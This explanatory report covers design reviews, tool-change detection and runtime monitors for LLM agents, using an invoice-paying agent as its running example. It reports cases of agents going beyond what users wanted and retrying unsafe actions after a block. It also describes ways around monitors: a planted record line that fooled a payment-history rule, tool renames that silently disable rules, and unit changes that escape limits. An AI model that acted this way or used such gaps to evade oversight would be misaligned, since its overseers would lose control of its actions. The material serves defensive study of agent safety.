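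These are rough estimates, because a changed registry record isn't always a new release and the sample came from official and popular servers. SchemaCaps also doesn't check descriptions, so the company would have to screen those automatically. A few large updates can make up most of the count. One server added the same two arguments to 37 tools at once, which a reviewer could approve or reject together.

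Rechecking only the servers that change most often would miss too many changes. In Bharti's data, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have found only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new servers. Software can compare the hashes of all 50 servers, so past changes are mainly useful for deciding which alerts a person should read first. Bharti recommends combining content binding with a regular sweep of every server. If the company swept all 50 once a quarter to repeat probes and check permissions, it would examine about four a week.

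### Agreeing on changes in advance

The company can decide in advance how to handle many changes. Regulators of medical devices and high-risk AI systems have faced the same problem. Their rules probably don't cover an agent that pays invoices, but they provide two approaches the company can follow.

A medical device manufacturer can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that a change to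 an approved device must be consistent with the plan and keep the device safe and effective. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the FDA's guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system already in use triggers new compliance duties, and whoever made the change may become legally responsible as the system's provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is less likely to count as substantial if the provider planned for it in the first conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An employer that buys a system to rank job applicants, then uses it to judge staff for promotion and adds video analysis, would probably be making a substantial modification. If the vendor replaced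 the underlying model with a newer version, the classification would depend partly on whether the vendor had planned for the replacement in the first assessment.

The American system is already operating. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and again in August 2025, but RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study that found most makers of AI-enabled devices were not using these plans. The EU rules are less settled. Legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product law. In June 2026, the postponement still needed formal adoption, and the European Commission had not published its guidelines on substantial modification.

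Both approaches can miss the effects of a change on connected systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, which advise on anaesthetic doses and monitor for complications. A planned update makes the first system more accurate but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the other two may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. A change plan for an agent therefore needs to include tests of the whole workflow.

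The invoice company could write a plan with the FDA's three parts. For `find_supplier`, the planned change might be new wording with the same schema. The method would be to screen the new text for hidden instructions and run 50 old invoices through the full workflow in a test environment. The impact assessment would cover the risk that a wrong lookup could delay a payment or propose the wrong supplier, which the manager should notice before approving the payment. If all 50 invoices produced the same supplier and amount as before, the new wording could go live without a meeting. The plan should not cover new hosts or tools that alter records, because tests on old invoices reveal little about either.

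## Measuring what each check catches and misses

Design reviews and runtime monitors each miss some faults, however well a company runs them. A review can cover every path in its model of the agent, but its result is only as accurate as that model. A monitor checks the calls the agent actually makes, so it provides no evidence about paths that the current run doesn't take.

Dantas and colleagues compare static checks with runtime monitors in their survey of 38 studies. If a workflow graph passes a static check, no run that follows the graph can break the rule that was checked. But the graph has to be finite and fixed in advance, and many agents make up their plans as they go. A monitor can handle such plans because it checks each action just before it happens, but it can't judge actions the model has not yet proposed. None of the 38 studies describes a method that covers whole plans and also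 works for open-ended ones. They give their lowest certainty rating both to the claim that static checks find structural defects in under a second, which rests on Agentproof alone, and to the claim that monitors achieve full compliance in narrow settings, which rests on two studies.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy meets three conditions:

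1. It judges each run separately, without reference to other runs.
2. Once a run has broken it, nothing that happens later can put that right.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy of this kind a safety property. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce it by recording only whether the program has read a file yet. The invoice company's rule that each payment needs its own earlier approval is also a safety property, because the monitor can detect a violation when the agent proposes the payment.

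A runtime monitor can't enforce a rule that the supplier must eventually confirm every payment. Ray (2026) uses a similar example in *What Can Be Enforced?* to adapt Schneider's result to agents whose actions can't be undone. The monitor can't reverse a payment once it goes out. If it blocks the payment for lack of a confirmation, it also stops runs in which the confirmation would have followed. If the company adds a deadline, the monitor can raise an alarm when the deadline passes, but the payment will already have gone out.

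Ray also examines policies that depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. The evidence a judge reads sets a minimum rate of false blocks for each miss rate. Combining several judges that read the same evidence cannot lower that minimum, so a company that has reached it needs better evidence, such as a customer record.

Neither check helps if the policy is wrong, and long policies make mistakes likely. The experiments with *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents, use a policy with 24 rules and numerous exceptions. Tether therefore offers what amounts to a design review of the monitor's rules. Users can write a short statement of what the policy must guarantee, and a language model then looks for either a proof that the guarantee holds, which the proof checker Lean verifies, or a sequence of actions that would break it.

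### Leaks that only a comparison can reveal

Schneider's first condition rules out policies about what an observer can infer. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one situation, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. The user is free at the same times in both, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But if the reason for the busy slot determines the choice, a recipient who knows the pattern can infer that the user has an interview.

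Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a name to rules like this one, which apply to the set of runs a system can produce. Pandey and colleagues write the assistant's rule as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

`if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))`

Here `low` is the request and other open inputs, and `hi` is the private context. D selects the part of that context the assistant may use, in this case the free and busy times. The assistant's message is `obs`, and α selects the part of it that matters, such as the slots offered. In words, two runs with the same request and the same permitted information must disclose the same thing.

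A monitor that checks one run at a time cannot catch these violations without raising false alarms. Any run discloses the same thing as itself, so a single run always satisfies the condition, and every flag the monitor raises is a false alarm.

Taint tracking has the same difficulty. The assistant sends only a free slot, which it may share, so there is no forbidden value to follow. A tracker could block every message sent after the assistant reads the private calendar, but this would also stop almost all the harmless messages. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six systems, including FIDES and CaMeL, and none of them compares runs.

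They also tested nine language models as judges, with 30 trials each. When the models checked one action at a time, eight never blocked the leak. The ninth blocked the leak in three trials and a harmless version in one, a small difference. All nine caught an obvious violation every time, so they were not simply lenient. When given both runs together, eight models caught the leak in all 30 trials and one caught it in 17.

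It is less clear whether agents leak in this way without encouragement. The researchers found no leaks in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Their first analysis had mistakenly reported a leak because the program counted a word that happened to differ between messages offering identical slots.

Some similar violations can be caught just by keeping track of what the agent has already shared. In 22 of 60 runs of another test, an agent running on a small open model shared more calendar information in total than its user had agreed to. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose left 20 violations. A guard that added up everything shared so far left none, and it blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

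The invoice company can test for comparison leaks before deployment. Suppose the agent emails suppliers about when to expect payment and must not reveal that the company is short of cash. A tester can give it the same invoice with a high bank balance and then a low one, and compare the payment dates it gives. Models vary from run to run, so the tester needs many pairs, and even then the result is statistical. It is easier to prevent the leak by having the agent write the email without access to the balance, so the balance can't influence the date.

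### What five general rules caught in recorded attacks

Theory doesn't show how often a monitor catches the violations it could in principle catch. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured this by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against rules about order and time. They used GPT-4o's runs on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden attacks, and 483 attacks from STAC, where a series of innocent-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

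Five general rules each require approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. A run counts as flagged if any of its calls triggers a rule.

| Recorded runs | Total | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 | 70.1% |
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 347 | 71.8% |
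| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 123 | 36 | 29.3% |

The last figure is uncertain because there were so few harmless runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.0% to 37.8%. Across the 22 models with recorded AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks.

The rules were supposed to check history, but the recordings contained very little of it. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools asks for approval. The rule "no payment without an approval" therefore prohibited all payments. In STAC, an approval came before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. Neither collection recorded the time of each call, so a rule such as "the consent must be less than 24 hours old" was impossible to test. As Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, a list of risky keywords would have produced the same results.

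Approvals are sometimes more common. Of 1,980 recorded runs from τ-Bench, where simulated customers converse with the agent, 52.5% contained explicit permission before a change to the records. But τ-Bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't provide the missing measurement.

The results for different kinds of task show what happens when a rule recognises only the type of action:

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
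|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack messages | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, attackers and legitimate users both want the agent to move money. The rules caught nearly every attack because they fired on nearly everything. Some of those catches may have been accidental, since an alarm about the user's own payment would count as flagging an attack elsewhere in the run. The invoice agent pays in most of its runs, so the payment rule would fire on almost all of them unless it had a record of approvals, which would limit it to unapproved payments.

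A more specific rule, which allowed a transfer if the recipient had already appeared in the account's records, did better. It flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, compared with 11 of 25 for the general payment rule used alone, but it also flagged fewer attacks (70.0%, down from 79.2%). Across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, it removed 75 false alarms and added none. Such a rule depends on the monitor's record of where each value came from, so the company has to protect that record from tampering.

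The timing of an alarm also matters. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it fired only at that call, and in the other 29.9% it never fired. A monitor that checks each call before it runs could block the final harmful call in the first two groups, but one that only sends an alert would leave little time to intervene even in the first.

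Sorting tools by name introduced errors. The software treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and so as an approval. This matched "slack", so adding someone to a Slack workspace silenced every later alarm in the run. After the correction, the share of Slack attacks flagged rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. A company that writes rules by tool name should test them for unintended matches like this one.

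Rules about actions are also a poor way to find harmful text. On R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved harms such as bad advice or privacy breaches, which don't depend on which tool the agent called.

All these figures measure alarms, and nobody knows how much harm the alarms would have prevented. The replay did not block any calls, and a live agent might respond to a refusal by trying something else. Ray shows that when blocking changes what an agent does next, recordings made without blocking may not be enough to work out how well the monitor would perform.

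### Which faults each check catches

The table below combines these results with the evidence on the other checks. Where a cell names no study, the entry is an inference from what the check examines, not a measurement. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the checks.

| Fault | Design review | Tool vetting | Change detection | Runtime monitoring | Data tracking |
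|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty workflow logic, such as an endless loop | Most: 84% of faulty workflows for Chen and colleagues | No: it examines one tool at a time | Flags a later edit, not the fault | Only when a run reaches the fault | No: it follows data, not steps |
| Approval missing on one path | Yes, on every path, if the labels are right: Xavier and colleagues | No: the tool may be fine | Flags a later edit, not the fault | Yes, when a run takes the path: 40 unapproved queries fell to 0 for Palumbo and colleagues | No, unless approval changes a label |
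| Password exposed in a settings file | Only if the review includes settings | Yes: Agent Audit, by Zhang and colleagues, checks for this | Only if the settings are in the baseline | No: request filters don't address it, according to the same researchers | No: the exposure is outside the run |
| Weakness in an honest tool's code | No: the graph contains only the tool's name | Most: 120 of 130 vulnerable servers in the VIPER-MCP test | Flags a new version, not the weakness | Known attack patterns: 48 of 48 for Yuan and colleagues | Can keep untrusted input away from the tool |
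| Tool malicious from the start | No: its description may look normal | Some: 6 of 8 for Ravindran and Deochake | No: the baseline already includes the fault | Effects on the company's own machines: 98% of familiar attacks for King and colleagues | Can keep secret data away from the tool |
| New tool or changed definition | Only if someone repeats the review | Only if someone submits the tool | Yes: the hash no longer matches | Blocks new tools if it denies by default | Only if it treats unknown tools as untrusted |
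| New code behind the same definition | No: the graph stays the same | Only if someone repeats it | Some: wrong values fell from 6.3% to 1.7% of calls with ProbeID | Only effects it can observe | No: the old labels still apply |
| Instructions hidden in data | Finds exposed paths: 73 of 100 reports were real for Wang and colleagues | No: the text arrives later | No: new data is normal | 70.1% of successful attacks flagged for Kekatos and colleagues | All attacks in one test by Costa and colleagues, with many tasks lost |
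| Leak that only a comparison of runs reveals | Only with paired test runs | No: the tool may be fine | No: nothing has changed | Not without false alarms: proved by Pandey and colleagues | Only by blocking most harmless messages too |
| Harmful wording in a permitted message | No: the text doesn't exist yet | No: the agent writes the text | No: nothing has changed | 23.6% of unsafe records for Kekatos and colleagues' rules | No: trusted data can still produce bad advice |

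None of the five checks reliably catches new code behind an unchanged tool definition, which is perhaps the most worrying change in the table for a company that relies on outside vendors.

### The missing head-to-head test

No independent study appears to have run a design review and a runtime monitor on the same set of agent faults. Xavier and colleagues compare the two only by discussing examples. In their view, their analysis would find a rarely used branch that skips an approval step, and a content filter would find a toxic reply.

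The closest thing to a shared test covers only tool vetting. *ToFu* (2026) compares its own analyser, which tests tool servers for security flaws, with five other kinds on 273 servers. The analyser's developers ran the comparison, so they had an interest in the result. The analysers often disagreed, largely because they were measuring different things. VIPER-MCP's source analysis flagged 48 servers, and its second stage confirmed exploits in 11. ToolFuzz, which looks for crashes and wrong answers, reported problems in 92. The analysers agreed only when they examined the same argument of the same tool, so a higher count does not mean better coverage.

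A clean result from one analyser is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. Pourleyli and Urmi (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, took 654 Python samples in which two standard scanners had found nothing. A language model identified 394 possible vulnerabilities in 235 of them. These were only candidates, which the researchers' system then tried to exploit in isolated containers. But a reviewer who relied on the scanners would have had no reason to examine any of them.

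Published coverage may not carry over to a company's own agents. In their study of OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks for static analysers contain no agent code, so good results on them don't predict good results on an agent.

### Measuring coverage with planted faults

A company can measure its own coverage by planting faults in a copy of its system and counting how many each check finds. For the invoice agent, the test could work as follows:

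1. Copy the agent into a test environment with invented suppliers and accounts that can't move real money.
2. Ask people who did not write the rules or carry out the review to plant 100 faults, spread over the classes in the table and including any past incidents.
3. Prepare a set of harmless changes and ordinary invoices too, so that a check that flags everything doesn't look perfect.
4. Stop adjusting the checks, then give the reviewers the faulty versions and run the monitor on inputs meant to trigger each fault.
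5. For every fault, record separately whether the review found it and whether the monitor did.

Some planted faults will never take effect. If a tester hides an instruction in an invoice and the model ignores it, the monitor has nothing to catch. Only 1,931 of the 6,680 attacks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed had succeeded, so they calculated coverage from those alone. The company should likewise calculate its monitor's coverage from the faults that took effect, and count the rest separately.

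Measuring what a monitor misses also requires a record of the agent's actions that doesn't come from the monitor. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect, some of which may bypass the monitor. Its method runs a fixed set of actions and compares the monitor's log with what the operating system recorded. It then classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a network filter. The monitor's log alone would omit any action that bypassed the monitor, so coverage would look better than it was.

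A test with 100 faults gives a rough estimate of the review's coverage. If the review finds 60, its true coverage of similar faults could plausibly be from 50% to 69%. If a single class has ten faults and the review finds six, its coverage of that class could plausibly be from 31% to 83%. The company can therefore estimate overall coverage from one such test, but it would need many more faults of a single class, such as hidden instructions, to measure coverage of that class.

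Suppose the review finds 60 of the 100 faults and monitoring finds 70. Their combined coverage depends on how many faults both of them found:

`found by at least one = 60 + 70 − found by both`

| Found by both | Found by at least one | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | Monitoring finds everything the review finds |
| 42 | 88 | The two checks miss faults independently |
| 30 | 100 | Each check finds everything the other misses |

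The middle row comes from multiplying the miss rates. If the checks are independent, both miss 40% × 30% = 12% of the faults, so together they find 88%. Having two coverage rates isn't enough to justify this figure, because there is usually no good reason to expect independence.

The two checks catch fewer faults together when they share a mistake. Suppose the review and the monitor use the same list of sensitive tools, and someone has left `edit_bank_details` off it. If 30 of the 100 planted faults involve that tool, both checks miss all 30. Together they can catch at most 70, and if monitoring finds all 70, the review adds nothing.

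Design review and runtime monitoring find more faults together when they are good at finding different kinds. Suppose that, of 100 faults, 50 are in the workflow and 50 are in the data. The review finds all 50 workflow faults and 10 data faults, for a total of 60. Monitoring finds 25 workflow faults and 45 data faults, for a total of 70. If they miss data faults independently, both miss about four of them, so together they find about 96 of the 100 faults.

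The records from the fifth step show which case the company is in, because they identify the faults both checks missed. Those faults deserve the most attention, since nothing else in the test would have stopped them. The total covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, so after a real incident the company should add the fault that caused it to the set and run the test again.

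## Keeping false alarms affordable

The harmless cases in that test show how often each check raises a false alarm, but a review's false alarms are much less disruptive than a monitor's. When a design review flags a safe data path, an engineer spends half an hour on it and records in the baseline why the path is safe. The review then doesn't flag it again until someone changes that part of the agent. A monitor's rule that misfires on one harmless payment will probably misfire on every similar payment, and each time it may stop the work.

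The company expected to make about six decisions a week about changed tools. Even if the review raised a false alarm on every one, they would take an engineer three hours a week. A monitor that raised 240 false alarms a day, at two minutes each, would take eight hours a day.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can easily produce that many. Suppose two of the company's 20,000 daily calls are harmful and the monitor detects 90% of harmful calls. Its benign firing rate is 1.2% of calls, the rate that Yuan and colleagues measured for Aegis. On an average day:

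```
true alarms  = 2 × 0.90       = 1.8
false alarms = 19,998 × 0.012 ≈ 240
precision    = 1.8 / 241.8    ≈ 0.7%
```

Someone would have to read about 134 alarms to find one real attack. With almost the same rates, the monitor in the earlier example had a precision of 7.5%, because that day had 20 harmful calls instead of two. Lowering the firing rate helps far more than improving detection:

| Benign firing rate per call | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
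|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 240 | 1.8 | 0.7% |
| 0.4% | 80 | 1.8 | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1.8 | 8.3% |
| 0.009% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |

If the monitor detected every attack but still fired on 1.2% of harmless calls, precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) would rise only to 0.8%. For half its alarms to be real, it could fire on no more than about one in 11,000 harmless calls.

A small test can't establish such a low rate. Yuan and colleagues used 500 harmless calls. Even if none had raised an alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 0.6%, or 120 false alarms a day for this company. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.009%, the company would need about 33,000 harmless calls with no false alarms. Its agents make that many calls in two days, so its own traffic is a much better test than a small benchmark.

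In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson did the same calculation for software that searches computer logs for signs of intruders. In the example, a small network produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from two intrusions. Even if the software caught all 20, a false alarm on one in every 100,000 harmless records would make a third of its alarms false. At the time, nobody had tested how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of industrial plants suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

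### From calls to tasks

A rate that looks small per call can interrupt many tasks. If false alarms are independent of one another, a task of 20 harmless calls has this chance of at least one:

`share of tasks interrupted = 1 − (1 − 0.012)^20 ≈ 21%`

False alarms would interrupt 11% of the company's typical ten-call runs and 70% of 100-call tasks. To interrupt no more than 1% of 20-call tasks, the monitor could fire on only about 0.05% of calls.

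But false alarms usually aren't independent. All six of Aegis's came from the same pattern for database queries. Suppose the company's agents perform 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each day, and all 240 false alarms come from 60 reporting tasks that each make four such queries. Only 6% of tasks would be interrupted, but they would be the same reports every day, and nobody would receive them until someone fixed the rule.

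Published rates are also measured over different sets of calls. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most actions inside a sandbox, and a second model reviews only those that need to leave it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate their company's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer refused seven, which is about 1% of reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions. Converting a rate per run to a rate per call also requires knowing how many calls each run had. Kekatos and colleagues' general rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, which would correspond to 8.3% of calls if every run had four calls, but 1.7% if every run had 20.

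### What people do with frequent prompts

A company might ask an employee to approve each risky call, so that a false alarm can be dismissed with a click. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even a perfect reviewer would approve almost all commands if almost all were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject many for being poor rather than dangerous.

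Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment and put a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt per session. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

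Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier, and testers with nothing at stake may have been less careful than real users. But having nothing at stake doesn't explain the decline during a session. A manager who approves invoices all day could become inattentive in the same way, which would weaken the approval step the company relies on.

People also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". False alarms can therefore reduce a monitor's coverage, because people remove the checks that annoy them.

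### How Google kept its warnings useful

Google had the same trouble with static analysis of its source code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to get engineers to use an analyser called FindBugs. In the first, engineers mostly ignored a dashboard that listed its findings. In the second, a company-wide effort in 2009, they reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44%, but fixed only 16%. In the third, warnings appeared in code review, and engineers lost confidence in them.

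Google came to judge its analysers by their "effective false positives", which are warnings that don't lead the developer to do anything useful. A correct warning counts as one if the developer doesn't understand it. Up to 10% of the warnings shown during code review may be effective false positives, because the developer is already reconsidering the code then. A check that stops the software from building must have none.

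Developers can mark a code-review warning as "not useful", and Google switches off an analyser that gets too many of these marks until its authors improve it. Sometimes rewording the warning is enough. One analyser correctly reported a fault in how programmers formatted text, but it received about one complaint a week. The complaints stopped after its authors rewrote the message to explain the restriction.

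Google later reported an overall effective false-positive rate of just under 5%. OpenAI made a similar choice with its code-review agent, accepting somewhat lower coverage so that developers would trust its findings. These standards are for review warnings. An alarm that stops a payment is more like a failed build, so the company should hold a blocking rule to a stricter standard.

### Letting a classifier decide

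Replacing the person with a classifier removes most interruptions, but the classifier makes its own mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, a slower second stage reasons about the call before deciding. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real calls by its own employees, and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

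| | Harmless calls blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If these rates applied to the invoice company, the second stage would reduce false blocks from about 1,700 a day to 80, but it would let through one more harmful call about every five days. That might be reasonable for supplier lookups, but one harmful payment that gets through could cost more than a year of interruptions. The 17% is also uncertain. It comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

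A false block disrupts work much less if the agent can continue. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the work. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code involves the user. In the Codex illustration, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals, so only three actions stopped for a person, compared with 720 if users had approved every action.

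### Blocking only the changes that matter

Some false alarms come from rules that treat every change as dangerous. Suppose the invoice agent reads Northfield Paper's record and prepares a payment. Before the payment goes out, an employee corrects the supplier's phone number. A rule that blocks payment whenever the record has changed would block this one, just as if someone had changed the bank account.

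Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested three such checks, which they call commit guards because each runs as the action takes effect. They used 16 operations on a real database, such as deleting a file or granting a role. Between the agent's read and its write, another program made either a harmless change or one that made the action unsafe:

| The guard blocks if | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions, all attempts |
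|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A condition for the action no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

The middle column covers 1,600 harmless changes, and the last covers 3,520 attempts, including some that a guard was right to block. No guard allowed an unsafe write in this test, whereas 45.5% of writes were unsafe without one. The gain in precision therefore did not reduce safety, and the condition check took only about a tenth of a millisecond longer than the record check.

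The researchers deliberately placed the changes between the read and the write, so a company would rarely see rates this high. In another test, programs changed records at random times. The guard that checked for any change to the record wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the programs' changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless. The number of false alarms from the same guard can therefore vary widely between companies, or between a quiet week and a busy one at the same company.

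The condition check works only if somebody has listed the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their rules didn't mention, such as an approval that had expired or a file that another job had started to use. The condition check let all five through. The two cruder guards blocked three, because those three altered the record itself. The other two appeared only in other tables, which none of the guards checked.

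Adding the missing condition may not be enough. When the researchers made the guard look for other jobs using a file, it still deleted the file if a job was registering its use at that moment. They fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record first, so the deletion waited and then checked again. For payments, the conditions should include the account number, the amount, a current approval and whether anyone has already paid the invoice.

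Where a company does compare versions, the monitor should store the number of the version the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number that the model wrote in its own request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Models sometimes wrote the wrong number, which could happen to match the record's new version. There were no unsafe writes when the software kept the number itself.

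A clear explanation can also reduce repeated alarms. After a correct block, agents retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. That fell to 1.6% when they were given the current record and the exact condition that had failed. The agents were small open models, so stronger models might need less help.

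### Tuning the monitor

A company can reduce false alarms in six steps:

1. Run each new rule on real traffic, logging its decisions without blocking anything.
2. Sort the alarms by rule and tool, and start with the largest groups of false alarms.
3. Narrow those rules with context, such as a supplier's payment history.
4. Block only actions that nobody can easily undo, and log the rest for later review.
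5. Check a sample of the calls that raised no alarm.
6. Repeat the process whenever a tool changes.

The agent platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) supports the first step. *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how a logging rule evaluates every request while the active rules still protect the system. The platform counts how often the new rule would have changed the decision. If a rule gives each call a risk score, AWS recommends collecting scores for days or weeks, then labelling samples of calls with high, middle and low scores to choose a threshold. The invoice company's trial should include the end of a month, when unusual payments are more common.

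After sorting the alarms, a company can often fix many of them with a few repairs. Yuan and colleagues suggest an exception for the affected tool, which would fix all six of Aegis's false alarms and leave the pattern active elsewhere. The company should make such exceptions centrally. Google found that letting individual developers hide warnings also hid faults in the analysers. One C++ analyser had been checking files in a different language, and nobody fixed it until Google removed the option to hide its results.

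Context makes rules more precise, but attackers may be able to tamper with it. Kekatos and colleagues' payment-history rule, which roughly halved false alarms in banking tasks, trusted any account that had appeared in a structured record. The researchers planted one line that looked like such a record and named the attacker's account. The rule then missed 94% of the 403 attacks it had previously flagged. They changed the rule to trust an account only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as it had originally, with no extra false alarms. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still evade the rule.

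Blocking only irreversible actions further reduces interruptions. Suppose 400 of the company's daily calls pay someone, send data out or delete records. At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, a monitor that could block only those calls would interrupt harmless work about five times a day instead of 240. Claude Code similarly lets edits inside a project skip the classifier because developers can review them through version control. For the invoice agent, the monitor could hold payments to new accounts but only log an oddly worded supplier search.

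The fifth step guards against narrowing the rules too far, but a random sample reveals little about rare attacks. If an employee checks 300 unflagged calls and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of all unflagged calls could still be harmful, or nearly 200 a day. The sample should therefore focus on payments, outgoing messages and calls that scored just below the threshold. Planting faults is a better way to measure what the monitor misses.

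### When a tool change alters the alarms

Suppose `send_payment` starts to take amounts in cents instead of dollars. A rule that holds payments above 10,000 would then fire on every payment over $100. The opposite change would be worse, because a limit of 1,000,000 cents, meant as $10,000, would become $1 million, and the false alarms would stop. Neither change would alter the argument's name or type, so comparing schemas would not detect either one.

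Renaming a tool can disable a rule that identifies it by name, as rules do in AWS's *Schema constraints*. The disabled rule would raise no false alarms, so it would look perfectly tuned on a dashboard. The logging trial has the same problem. AWS treats a long run of zero changed decisions as a sign that a rule won't block current traffic, but a rule that matches nothing also changes no decisions.

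AWS can check that rules refer to real tools and inputs by comparing them with a schema built from the tools' descriptions. The company should repeat this check after every tool change. It should also test each rule with one call the rule must block and one it must allow, in an environment where no money can move. Test payments of $9,000 and $11,000 would reveal a renamed payment tool or a change from dollars to cents.

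Someone also has to decide carefully which rules apply to each new tool. Kekatos and colleagues replayed the same recorded runs with four ways of sorting tools by type of risk. The share of runs flagged ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% for successful attacks and from 26.0% to 43.9% for harmless runs.

The company should therefore track how many alarms each rule triggers and investigate sudden drops as well as sudden rises. An unexplained shift may be the first sign that a vendor has changed the code behind a tool.
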